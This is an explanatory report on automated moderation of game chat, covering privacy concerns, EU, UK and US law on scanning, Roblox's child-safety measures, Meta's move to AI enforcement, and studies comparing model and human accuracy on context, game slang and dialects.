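The study proposes alternatives in which AI could act as a teacher, guardian, advocate or "upstander", a bystander who steps in to support the target of abuse. It recommends that companies explain how their systems reach decisions, collect no more data than they need, allow for the diversity of players, and leave complex cases to people.

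Sparrow and her colleagues did not aim to measure how common these views are, and 26 interviews could not show that. Their interviewees did not want scanning to end. They thought AI was necessary to make games safer, because human moderators cannot catch everything among millions of players. The study is therefore better evidence for limits and explanations than for a ban on scanning. Its recommendations for human judgement and minimal data collection also conflict. A reviewer needs to know about the castle to judge Sam's message, but an operator that collects as little data as possible may have no record of it.

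### The law in December 2026

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. In 2021 the EU made a temporary exception that let providers voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse material and attempts to solicit children. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed extending the exception to August 2027 under strict conditions. According to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026), providers could have looked only for known material or material that users or trusted organisations had flagged, and only among people whom a judicial authority had reason to suspect. Parliament then rejected an extension by a single vote, according to Sims's *The EU just revived a law* (2026), and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

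The exception came back in July, although more members of Parliament opposed the member states' plan to revive it than supported it. Rejecting the plan needed an absolute majority of 361, and IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* gives the result as 314 for rejection, 276 against and 17 abstentions. Parliament added an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states gave final approval on 23 July, and the exception now runs until 3 April 2028, according to Bicer (2026), in *EU reinstates temporary rules allowing online child abuse detection*. Providers that use it must assess the effect on data protection, prefer less intrusive technology where possible and have people review the results. Privacy campaigners fought hardest for the exclusion of encrypted messages, but it does little for players because operators such as Roblox leave their chat unencrypted.

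Negotiations on permanent rules were still open at the start of December. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable on the positions. At least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches only of specific users, only for known material, and only with advance approval. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament insisted on a judge's permission. Negotiators hoped the round scheduled for 8 December would be the last. If it fails, the temporary exception continues.

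For games, this dispute matters mainly because of grooming. "Known material" means images already confirmed as abuse, which software can match against a database. Text-only chat contains nothing to match. If Parliament's version became law and applied to game chat, these rules would not give operators permission to search text for signs of grooming, which is all that Sentinel does.

The confidentiality rules may not apply to game chat, however. The EU's 2018 telecoms code excludes services in which messaging is only a minor feature tied to another service, and its preamble mentions chat in online games as a possible example, depending on how the chat works. Team chat that ends with the match looks like a minor feature, but Fortnite's direct messages look more like an ordinary messenger because they connect friends even when they aren't playing together. If a game's chat falls outside the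 confidentiality rules, the operator needs no exception from them, though it must still obey general data protection law. Netzpolitik.org lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan under the exception. Roblox, Epic and Riot all scan chat but are not on the list, perhaps because they consider their chat a minor feature or rely on another legal basis. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for permanent rules would remove the doubt by covering messaging even where it is a minor feature, with game chat as a named example.

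The exception covers only child sexual abuse and solicitation, so an operator whose chat falls under the confidentiality rules can't use it to justify searching friends' messages for minor offences such as insults.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers games in which users can talk to each other, but it bars Ofcom, the regulator, from using its codes of practice to recommend software that scans private messages. Ofcom can still order a particular service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content in private or public messages. Whether a message counts as private depends on factors such as how many people can read it and how easily they can share it. A direct message between two players would almost certainly be private, while chat in a lobby open to any player probably would not.

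US federal law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to NCMEC once they know about it. Since 2024 this duty has also covered the online enticement of children, which includes much of what people call grooming. Under the same law, companies need not monitor users or search for such cases. One reason is that the Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching, and a company that searched on the government's orders might count as its agent. A perverse result is that a company that never looks will seldom learn of anything it must report.

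So in all three places, operators are largely free to decide whether to scan private game chat, unless Ofcom has ordered them to. Opponents find this unsatisfactory even when an operator chooses well, because no judge or legislature has considered whether searching any particular player is justified.

### Acting only on reports, and blocking

Opponents' most common alternative is not to monitor private chat until someone in the conversation complains. According to Sims, digital-rights campaigner Patrick Breyer, one of the best-known critics of the EU exception, argues that user reports and targeted scanning under a warrant work better than scanning everyone. Epic already follows a similar rule in Fortnite's private channels when all participants are adults.

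The rule works well when the recipient can recognise the harm. A player who receives an insult or a threat knows it, and two friends who insult each other for fun will not complain. Lee laughed at Sam's message, so it would never have reached a reviewer. Operators point out that the rule works badly for grooming, because the child often says nothing. Friends may also stay silent about a player who writes of suicide or plans violence against someone else.

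Even people who recognise abuse often don't report it. Galwey, Jovic and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Designing AI Tools for Inclusive Online Environments*, surveyed 230 girls, young women and gender-diverse people aged 14 to 25 about harassment online, mostly on social media and not only in games. Blocking the harasser was the most common response, at 74%, and 55% ignored the harassment. Respondents largely regarded platforms' reporting tools as ineffective. Players in the Melbourne interviews also felt that their reports went unanswered. Game companies can fix some of this, and ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, advises them to thank players for each report and tell them what action followed. But an operator that relied on reports alone would first have to persuade players that reporting is worth the trouble.

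Blocking is quick and gives the company no new access to anyone's messages, but it protects only the person who does it, and a blocked groomer can move on to another child. Galwey and her colleagues are developing a middle course, an optional dashboard that detects abusive comments and documents them for the target, who decides whether to filter, block or report. Their respondents most liked the help with recording harassment and drafting a report. The software still scans messages, but for the recipient, who can turn it off.

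### Age-limited contact and the Australian tests

To prevent grooming, opponents of scanning would rather stop strangers from reaching children than read what the strangers write. Australia provided an unusually direct test of this approach. Papers from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), describe games as a place where offenders first contact children. Roblox, as a gaming service, is exempt from Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, according to Shepparton News (2026), so children there depend on the platform's own limits. Roblox introduced age-checked chat in Australia on 3 December 2025 and told the regulator at the end of that year that it had delivered on its safety commitments. In February 2026, the regulator said in *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming* that it remained highly concerned, and it went on to test the platform itself.

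In August eSafety announced it had found that adults on Roblox could send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. It also found that adults and children could read and answer one another's posts in forums outside the games. Anyone on Roblox could see a child's profile, interests and list of connections, and the child could not hide them.

These gaps are serious because an adult who can see a child's interests and friends has most of what they need to write a convincing first message. But the regulator tested whether contact was possible, and its announcement does not describe any cases of adults grooming children through these routes. Sending a connection request is also different from having a conversation. Roblox says it meets its legal obligations, and a spokesperson told EFTM (2026) that it had fulfilled its commitments to eSafety over the previous 12 months.

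Operators can fairly take the Australian results as a warning against relying on contact limits alone. Roblox had more reason than almost any other company to get those limits right, because a regulator was watching, but it still left openings through its forums and friend requests. Engadget's *Roblox vows to make changes* notes that children have also fooled the company's age checks. If an adult gets past these measures, scanning may be the only safeguard left.

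Opponents can reply that Roblox was scanning chat throughout this period, and that scanning did nothing to close the gaps. Most of the remedies eSafety obtained are ones opponents favour. In a court-enforceable undertaking, Roblox agreed to stop adults from contacting unknown children without parental consent, to make children's accounts private by default, and to tell users the outcome of their complaints. It also agreed to engage an independent auditor to assess its safety measures, including the age estimates. Roblox had three months, until November 2026, to make the changes. The announcement lists no new scanning, although eSafety did not suggest that Roblox should scan less.

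Age limits also reduce privacy, because every Roblox player who wants to chat has to pass an age check. The existing system asks for either a facial estimate or a government identity document, but in a May 2026 settlement with the state of Nevada, the company agreed to require both. Players who object to a stranger reading their party chat may also object to handing over a passport. But age checks happen rarely and reveal nothing about what players say to friends, while scanning continues for as long as they keep talking.

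The simplest limit is to leave chat off until someone turns it on. Roblox now does this for its youngest users, whose "Kids" accounts start with chat off and come with parental controls. A groomer can't message a child whose chat is off, and the operator has no messages to scan. But the child can't talk to friends in the game either, and may move to another app, where the operator can't see the messages and the parent may not either. Once a parent turns chat on, the operator again has to decide whether to scan it.

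## The case for letting the model decide without a reviewer

Supporters of automated flagging want a person to check the serious flags, but others think the person adds little and the software should decide. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the largest company moving toward letting software decide, so most of the evidence comes from social media and has to be used in place of evidence from games.

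The first argument for letting the model decide is speed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system for Twitter in which software ranks posts and people check them. Even on conservative assumptions about the work, platforms' reported staffing was too small to moderate a high share of the hate speech. Game chat leaves even less time for review. If Sam sends Lee an abusive message and a reviewer opens it the next morning, the reviewer can punish Sam, but Lee will already have read it.

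Reviewers also disagree. Roblox's 80% standard for agreement among its labellers suggests that it tolerates a fair amount of disagreement. Software can give the same answer to the same message every time, though that answer may be wrong. The work also harms some reviewers, who spend their days on the worst things users send. Without a reviewer, no stranger reads Sam's messages to Lee. That wouldn't satisfy anyone who regards the scan itself as a search, but it would remove the part many players find creepiest.

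These arguments carry little weight if the software makes many more mistakes than the people it replaces. Meta claims that it makes fewer.

### Meta's 13%

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. For some kinds of content, Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources thought the main motive was to save billions of dollars. Meta denied this and cited quality, saying that in its tests the models made 13%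 fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations.

Both figures are relative. If people made 100 mistakes on some set of posts, the models made 87, and if people found 100 violations, the models found 110. Neither figure reveals how often anyone was wrong. For a rough sense of scale, Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that more than 87% of its removals on Instagram were correct in late 2025. If 13 in every 100 removals were wrong, a cut of 13% would leave about 11. (The Instagram figure covers software and reviewers together, so it isn't the baseline Meta used.)

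Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that nobody outside Meta has verified the claim, and that the available accounts don't explain how the company ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. It is also unclear which of two models the 13% figure refers to. Meta had been using Google's Gemini, and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the company told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

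It is also unclear which humans the models beat, because Meta mentions only "humans" in its public statement of the 13%. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes two comparisons. Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", and it deploys the system once it consistently does better than "our current methods of content enforcement". The second standard could be much lower, because current methods include older software and outsourced reviewers.

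The results Meta has described come mostly from fraud, impersonation and sexual solicitation. On adult sexual solicitation, its systems caught more than twice as much violating material as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Since the average improvement across all categories is 13%, other categories probably gained very little, and some may have got worse. This is only a suspicion, because the figures may come from different tests. Meta hasn't published a separate result for threats or insults between friends, which is the result a game operator would most want.

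One of Meta's examples does support the case for games. Its software stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each change looks harmless to a person reviewing the account, but the software identified the combination as a threat. A model could likewise read two years of Sam and Lee's chat, along with the game's record of who flooded whose mine, much faster than a reviewer could. The operator would have to supply those records, but a reviewer would need them too.

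Somebody also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company estimates its share of correct removals, describes people labelling a sample of the removed posts. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles any disagreement. If Meta tested its models in a similar way, the models beat one group of people as judged by another, more careful group. Changes in labelling can also shift the estimates. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and workflows that changed how people labelled the samples.

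### What Meta's employees told the Guardian

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published a much less flattering account from anonymous Meta employees, which Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One employee called the change "really a mess". Moderation had shrunk to "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their people, and an employee who tried to raise a problem with certain teams found that they no longer existed. The systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Users found it harder than before to reach anyone who could help undo such a mistake, even with a contact inside the company.

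Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone on its platforms. It said there was no basis for claims that it enforces them according to politics or advocacy. It also repeated the 13% and 10% figures and added that people can appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Moderation can improve on average while getting worse for satire in a smaller language. A system that makes fewer mistakes per decision can also make more in total if it decides many more cases. And a software fault can affect many queues at once, while a careless reviewer affects only one. Late in 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period. Meta didn't blame its new models, but they would be just as vulnerable to that kind of bug.

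Counts by outside groups don't settle the matter. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These are only the cases one organisation managed to document, and the number may have risen because more people had heard of the group. An incident also isn't necessarily a mistake, or the work of AI.

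When the plan came out, four co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its content decisions, had asked for better evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues thought the change could reduce wrongful removals and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results. An outsider would need those results to choose between the company's account and its employees'.

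### Other comparisons of people and models

Published comparisons are less favourable to the models than Meta's. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep adverts away from unsuitable videos, of six models against its own professional reviewers. The models and reviewers had to decide whether each of 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram featured drugs, alcohol or tobacco, showed death, injury or war, or was children's content. The reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video.

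The study ranks everyone by F1, a single score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for all the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found as many of the relevant videos as the reviewers did, but it was wrong about 16 of every 100 videos it flagged, compared with two for the reviewers. All the models labelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two of them mistook a lawn-care company's "grass dealer" for a cannabis dealer. The reviewers made mistakes too. One failed to recognise a fictional serial killer whom every model identified.

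The human score may be too high, because a senior colleague at the same company produced it by checking a sample of the reviewers' work and may have been lenient. The models are also well over a year old, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. Still, in this test, people who had watched the material were much better than the models at avoiding false flags, and their work cost about 65 cents a video.

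Newer models still have this problem. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* included GPT-5.1, which was released after the researchers had collected their tweets. In every language, fully automatic moderation would have either removed large amounts of harmless material or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. The most common mistake, which online players will recognise, was treating offensive tweets as hate speech. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the software scored as most hateful, 38% on average were merely offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group. The software was much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them, so the study supports using it to choose what reviewers read first.

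Models can also disagree with people without being wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) had seven language models label comments on news articles as toxic or not, and compared their labels with people's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The models scored between 0.22 and 0.33. When the best model was set to flag about as many comments as people had, it caught only 38% of the comments that people called toxic. But kappa doesn't show who was right, and different people might have labelled the comments differently.

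People are capable of much closer agreement. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers independently judged posts from the social network Bluesky, with access to the full text and images, and reached a kappa of 0.81. They had written the study and knew the policy well, so they weren't typical reviewers. But their agreement suggests that some of the inconsistency that supporters of automation complain about comes from the conditions of review.

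### Hurried reviewers are a low bar

A model that beats hurried reviewers might not beat reviewers with time and context. If reviewers working at speed get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes gets 87 wrong. The same reviewers, given ten minutes a case and the game's records, might get only 50 wrong. These numbers are invented, but nothing Meta has published rules them out.

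Supporters can answer that no operator is offering reviewers ten minutes a case. An operator has to choose between the model and the reviewers it can afford, so the model should be compared with a hurried reviewer. I think this is a good answer for everyday insults, which arrive by the million, but a poor one for the gravest cases, which are much rarer. Sentinel's reports to NCMEC in early 2025 averaged roughly seven a day. Even if Roblox's analysts opened many times that number of conversations, the company could afford to let them read slowly.

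The comparison also ignores how the two work together. When a model flags and a person checks, a penalty needs both to agree. Suppose a model flags 100 messages, 13 of them wrongly. A mediocre reviewer clears eight of the 13 innocent players but also lets off 15 of the 87 real offenders. The reviewer has made 20 mistakes, more than the model's 13, yet five innocent players receive a penalty instead of 13. An operator might welcome that exchange for permanent bans and refuse it for muted messages. (It also depends on the reviewer being willing to overrule the software.)

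### Messages and accounts

In games, software already decides alone about individual messages. Roblox, for example, has used it to rewrite profanity since March 2026. If the software misjudges a line, the recipient reads something tamer than the sender wrote, and the sender can try again. A drawback of rewriting, compared with blocking, is that the recipient may read words the sender never chose. Fortnite's emojis are a cruder substitute, but nobody would mistake them for the sender's own words.

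A penalty on an account is different because it also affects the player's later conversations. An operator can lift a chat ban after an appeal, but it can't make up for the two weeks when the player couldn't talk to friends. A mistaken report to the police is even harder to undo. Small actions can also add up. A player whose dialect repeatedly triggers the filter may lose more conversation over a year than a player wrongly banned for a day.

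At Meta, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to law enforcement. But someone who decides only appeals sees a case after the account is disabled, and doesn't see it at all if the user gives up on appealing.

### Choosing which cases the model may decide

An operator can let the model decide some cases alone. Under conditional delegation, people choose in advance the kinds of case in which they trust the model to act without a reviewer. All other cases go to a reviewer, another model or nobody.

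*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with 240 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about moderation. The model learned to recognise toxic comments from about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half the participants worked with other Wikipedia comments, and half with comments from Reddit, a discussion site the model had not been trained on.

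Each participant searched the comments for a word, looked at the results and decided whether to make the word a rule. Each had to submit at least ten rules. Three of the four groups could see the model's classifications, and two of these also saw explanations of them. In these three groups, a rule reported a comment if it contained the word and the model classified it as toxic. The fourth group worked without the model, and its rules reported every comment containing the word, much as many volunteer moderators' tools do. Participants earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules caught and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones.

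On both sites, the model had higher precision when it acted only within people's rules than when it acted on everything. On Wikipedia, combining the model with the word rules also beat using the rules alone. "You" was a useful rule there because the model could usually distinguish an attack on someone from an ordinary use of the word, which a word list can't do.

On Reddit, the combination did not beat the plain word rules, and participants who saw a list of the words the model relied on most did worse than those who had no model. The list had steered some of them towards a common swear word that Reddit users also put in harmless comments. Even at a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the model's own flags on Reddit comments were right. It wrongly flagged a Pakistani player's complaint that a game had banned him for a word he had used about himself for years.

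A game operator that buys a general-purpose classifier is closer to the Reddit half of the experiment, while one that trains a classifier on its own labelled chat is closer to the Wikipedia half. The payment scheme penalized a wrong report by as much as it rewarded a correct one. That may be about right for hiding a comment, but it gives far too little weight to the software's mistakes when the outcome is a ban. The experiment also didn't measure what happened to comments outside the rules, so it can't show whether reviewers would have handled them well.

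The 2022 model is long out of date, but the division of labour is still current. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar scheme in which language models handle easy cases quickly and people keep the hard ones. This scheme depends on telling the easy cases from the hard ones, which is difficult.

One approach is to have the model rate its confidence in each decision. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that sending people the half of cases in which models were least confident lowered the error rate on the rest, by an amount that varied between models. On average, though, the models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy. Unlike conditional delegation, this approach uses the model's own confidence to choose which cases go to people, and no person has examined where the model can be trusted.

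Another possible signal is how long a model reasons in writing before it answers. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

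Models chose the same post as the person 75% to 95% of the time on the pairs they reasoned about least, but only 51% to 63% of the time on the pairs they reasoned about most, close to the 50% expected by chance. These pairs had no correct answer and only one person judged each, so the lower agreement doesn't show that models are worse than people at hard cases. But an operator that lets a model decide such cases alone is choosing one defensible opinion over another, and that choice won't show up in an average error rate.

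The length of the model's reasoning tracked people's response times much more closely for kinds of case than for single cases. Across combinations of slurs, the two correlated at 0.85 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, but across individual decisions they correlated at only 0.15 to 0.19. This suits conditional delegation, because people using it also sort cases by kind.

Both signals could miss Sam's message. The models in Davidson's experiment reasoned least when one post contained an obvious cue, such as a racist slur beside harmless language. "I'm burning it down tonight" is also an obvious cue, so a model might judge it quickly and very confidently. People can avoid this problem by writing a rule in advance, if someone who knows the game helps write it. In a game where players can set fire to each other's castles, the rule could require a reviewer for any threat of arson.

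## Where the meaning of game chat is lost

A rule about arson helps only if someone has considered that players may be talking about burning castles in the game. A single line of chat also leaves out the surrounding messages, the history between two friends and the tone of voice. It may contain game slang, a quoted insult, role-play or a language the model handles poorly. Any of these can make an innocent player look guilty, and most can also hide a real offence.

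### One line at a time

People who are busy playing don't write much. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) found that 34.7% of 20.2 million messages on Twitch, where viewers chat while they watch someone play, were a single word. Players in the middle of a match have even less time to type than those viewers, so a classifier that scores one message at a time has very little text to judge.

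A message is easy to flag wrongly when it is read without the ones before it. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, an audit by researchers at the University of Arizona and Arizona State University published in May 2026, includes "HELP IM DYING" among its self-harm messages. The player may well have been in distress, but someone whose character is losing a fight could type the same words. The earlier messages would usually make clear which it was.

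Filters can miss harm that builds up over several lines, each harmless on its own. In one exchange from the audit, a player wanted to see another, someone asked for an address, and a later message proposed meeting that day. A filter that judges each line separately is unlikely to stop any of them.

### The Roblox audit

Roblox gives outsiders no direct access to chat data, so the researchers joined public servers of four popular games, recorded 336 hours of screen video in 2024 and 2025, and used text-recognition software to read the chat window. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, in versions of the games for players aged 9 and over and 13 and over. The software recovered about 92% of the messages in two hours of chat that the researchers had also copied out by hand.

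This method captures only chat that anyone on the server could read, so the results may not hold for direct messages between friends. The researchers also saw the chat only after Roblox had filtered it, and hash marks hid part of 88,273 messages, about one in 23. The audit can therefore show what the filter missed, but not how often it blocked something innocent. A visible message also doesn't prove that Roblox did nothing about it, because a system such as Sentinel can flag a conversation for an analyst without hiding any of it.

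Much of the harmful chat was still visible after filtering. Players asked one another for their ages, locations and pictures, and suggested moving to other apps. The researchers also found sexual propositions, racist insults, threats of severe violence and statements about self-harm, and one player had posted someone else's password. The filter hid single swear words well and sometimes hid a whole phrase, but the rest of the exchange often made the insult obvious. Players whose messages Roblox had filtered before often found ways around the filter. A small group of users sent most of the harmful material.

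Two million messages were too many to read closely, so the researchers used a language model of their own choosing, not Roblox's filter, to select which ones to look at. They divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages, which they called conversations, and tested four models on 2,000 of them. Two people had labelled these by hand and found 287 unsafe. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a precision of 31.39% and a recall of 71.43%. (A table in the paper gives the precision as 31.93%, which fits its other figures better.) The model found about 205 of the unsafe conversations but also flagged roughly 440 harmless ones, so about two in three of its flags were wrong even though it could read 50 messages at once.

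The researchers then ran the model on the whole collection, and it labelled 5,208 conversations "Absolutely UNSAFE". They checked a selection of these high-confidence flags by hand. This time 322 were right and 118 were wrong, a precision of 73%.

| Reason for the flag | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to another platform | 37 | 3 | 93% |
| Bullying and harassment | 51 | 9 | 85% |
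| Requests for personal information | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Threats and violence | 49 | 11 | 82% |
| Profanity | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Hate speech | 29 | 11 | 73% |
| Self-harm | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Grooming | 54 | 26 | 68% |
| Sexual content | 39 | 41 | 49% |
| All | 322 | 118 | 73% |

The same model produced both precision figures, but the researchers changed what counted as a flag. The model chose among four labels, from "Absolutely SAFE" to "Absolutely UNSAFE". In the test on 2,000 conversations, the researchers wanted to miss as little as possible, so they counted every label except "Absolutely SAFE" as a flag, even "Possibly SAFE". In the later check they counted only "Absolutely UNSAFE", which amounts to raising the threshold. They didn't measure recall at this stricter setting, so the 73% precision from the later check can't be paired with the 71% recall from the earlier test.

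They also picked conversations by category in the later check, while the first test used a random sample. That probably made little difference, since weighting each category by its size still gives about 73%. But the checkers knew that the model had flagged every conversation they read, which could have made them more likely to agree with its flags.

A flag could count as correct even when nobody was in danger. The researchers instructed the model to treat mild swearing such as "damn", and any talk of being gay or lesbian, as clearly unsafe. They also counted fantasy violence as a violation because children might read it. The instruction about sexuality may help explain why more than half the flags for sexual content were wrong, though this is a guess.

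Grooming was the most common pattern in the sample the researchers reviewed, as Help Net Security reported, but not necessarily the most common offence on the servers. The researchers read each category until they stopped finding new patterns, so they read more from the more varied categories. Across the whole collection, the model assigned more conversations to profanity and to bullying than to grooming.

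### Game words

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's channel during a chess podcast about the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, citing "harmful and dangerous" content. YouTube restored the channel within 24 hours and gave no specific reason. Radić suspected that talk of black against white had caused the block.

His guess inspired an experiment. For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020), Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels on YouTube. They then read 1,000 of the comments that at least one classifier had flagged. Of these, 82.4% contained no hate speech, 11.9% did, and the researchers couldn't decide about the other 5.7%. One wrongly flagged comment began "White's attack on Black is brutal".

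Both classifiers are now outdated, and neither was trained on chess comments. One was trained on Twitter posts and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum. Each flagged 1.25% of the comments or less, but hate speech was so rare among chess fans that most of the flagged comments were mistakes. The mistakes are still instructive because "attack", "threat" and "capture" describe normal play in chess, as in most games.

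Training on chat from the game itself can largely solve the vocabulary problem. *CONDA*, a dataset from 2021, contains 44,869 messages from 1,921 matches of Dota 2. Each word is labelled as toxic, a character name, a Dota term, general game slang, a pronoun or something else. *In-game Toxic Detection* (Jia, 2026) describes a contest in which 312 teams tried to predict these labels. The winning model was tiny, and it succeeded partly by counting how often each word had received each label in the training data and adding those proportions to its own scores. If "gg", short for "good game", had always been labelled as slang, this made the model much more likely to label it as slang again.

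The winner's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.6% on toxic words and 98.1% on Dota terms. A model based on the transformer BERT had scored 97.2% and 91.4%. These results suggest that an operator with labelled chat from its own game can avoid confusing a hero's name with an insult. But the contest covered only one game, and a system that depends on counting old chat will have to start again whenever players invent new words.

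Knowing what a word usually means isn't enough, either. Players type "gg" to thank their opponents, but also sarcastically when a teammate has ruined the match. Fuchs and colleagues marked frequent Twitch messages such as "gg" as harmless in advance to save computing time. That is sensible with 20 million messages, though it must miss a few taunts. The risk is greater with "kill" and "burn". A classifier that has learned to ignore these words in a war game will flag fewer jokes like Sam's, but it may also miss threats against real people.

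### Friends, quotations and characters

One of the Twitch messages that the model classified as bullying reads "bro you are the most useless supp ever" ("supp" means support, the player whose job is to help the others). This is an insult from a stranger but more likely teasing from a friend. The three researchers who checked the model judged 100 messages for toxicity, reading each with the preceding ten seconds of chat, and they often disagreed. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55, and the model's agreement with them was almost the same, at 0.53.

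This is a decent result for the model, but it also shows how little ten seconds of chat can reveal. Neither the model nor the researchers had any information on whether the speaker was a stranger or someone who turned up every night to tease the same streamer. Not knowing the relationship can also hide harm. An affectionate message between two apparent classmates may be alarming if one of them is an adult who met the child last week.

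Who is speaking also matters for slurs that some members of a group use among themselves. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's sister company Jigsaw, using about five million queries. None of the test material came from games, though game studios can buy such services. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. In one test of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

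The services also flagged counter-speech, in which someone objects to hatred and often has to repeat it. When players ask a moderator to look at what another player called them, a text classifier can easily mistake the complaint for a second offence. Emarat Al Youm's *آباء يواجهون «روبلوكس» بمخاوف الاستدراج والابتزاز الإلكتروني للأطفال خلال «القمة الشرطية»* (2026), an Emirati newspaper's report from a police conference in Dubai, includes a Roblox manager's account of a graver case, in which a child revealed in a message that his father was abusing him. Roblox took the message seriously, and the father was found to have abused at least one other son. A filter that simply blocked descriptions of violence could have blocked the child's message.

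Hatred that avoids slurs, however, often gets through. In a collection of indirect hate speech, Amazon's service missed 52% of the hateful texts, Microsoft's 64% and Jigsaw's 75%. Software generated some of these texts, so the exact figures may not apply to insults that people write themselves. But all of the services also had trouble with indirect hatred in texts written by people.

Role-play is similarly difficult to judge, because players may not mean what their characters say, as with the quarrelling characters of the Elder Scrolls Online guild. On Roblox, the auditors found a player describing how they had put a demon inside a character and made her jump off a roof. They counted this as violent content that the filter should have caught. That is a fair reading if the rule forbids violent images in front of nine-year-olds, but if it forbids threats, flagging the line would be a mistake,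 because nobody threatened anyone.

An operator can't simply exempt role-play. The auditors also describe sexual conversations that began as role-play and gradually became more explicit. A groomer can say the chat was only a story, and the first few messages may look like one.

### Dialects and languages

Hartmann and colleagues review earlier research which found that classifiers associate features of African American English with hate speech. A classifier can therefore flag a speaker of that dialect for a sentence that would pass in standard English. Children often write in nonstandard English too. The Roblox auditors had to cope with misspellings, abbreviations and young players' slang, and they admit they may not have recognised all of it.

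In an international match, players may switch language in the middle of a message. A Spanish speaker who asks for the "escudo negro" wants the black shield, but a model that processes the message as English could flag "negro" as a racial term. Software that identifies the language first would help, but it is less accurate on shorter texts. Moderation can also miss harmful messages in other languages. The Roblox auditors told their model to treat all text in other languages as safe, which was reasonable in a study of English chat, where only 33 of the 2,000 test conversations were in another language, but an operator that did the same would let through any threat in Arabic.

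The game company Ubisoft has measured some of these differences in its own games. Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025), in *Unified Game Moderation*, describe a version of ToxBuster, Ubisoft's chat classifier, that covers several games and languages. About 80% of the chat in the two games they examined was in English. They scored the classifier by macro F1, which averages the F1 for each category, so that rare kinds of abuse count as much as common ones. An earlier version scored about 45% in English on one of the games. In other languages, the new version's scores ranged from 59% for German to 19% for Japanese.

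| Language | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| German | 58.9% | 56.8% |
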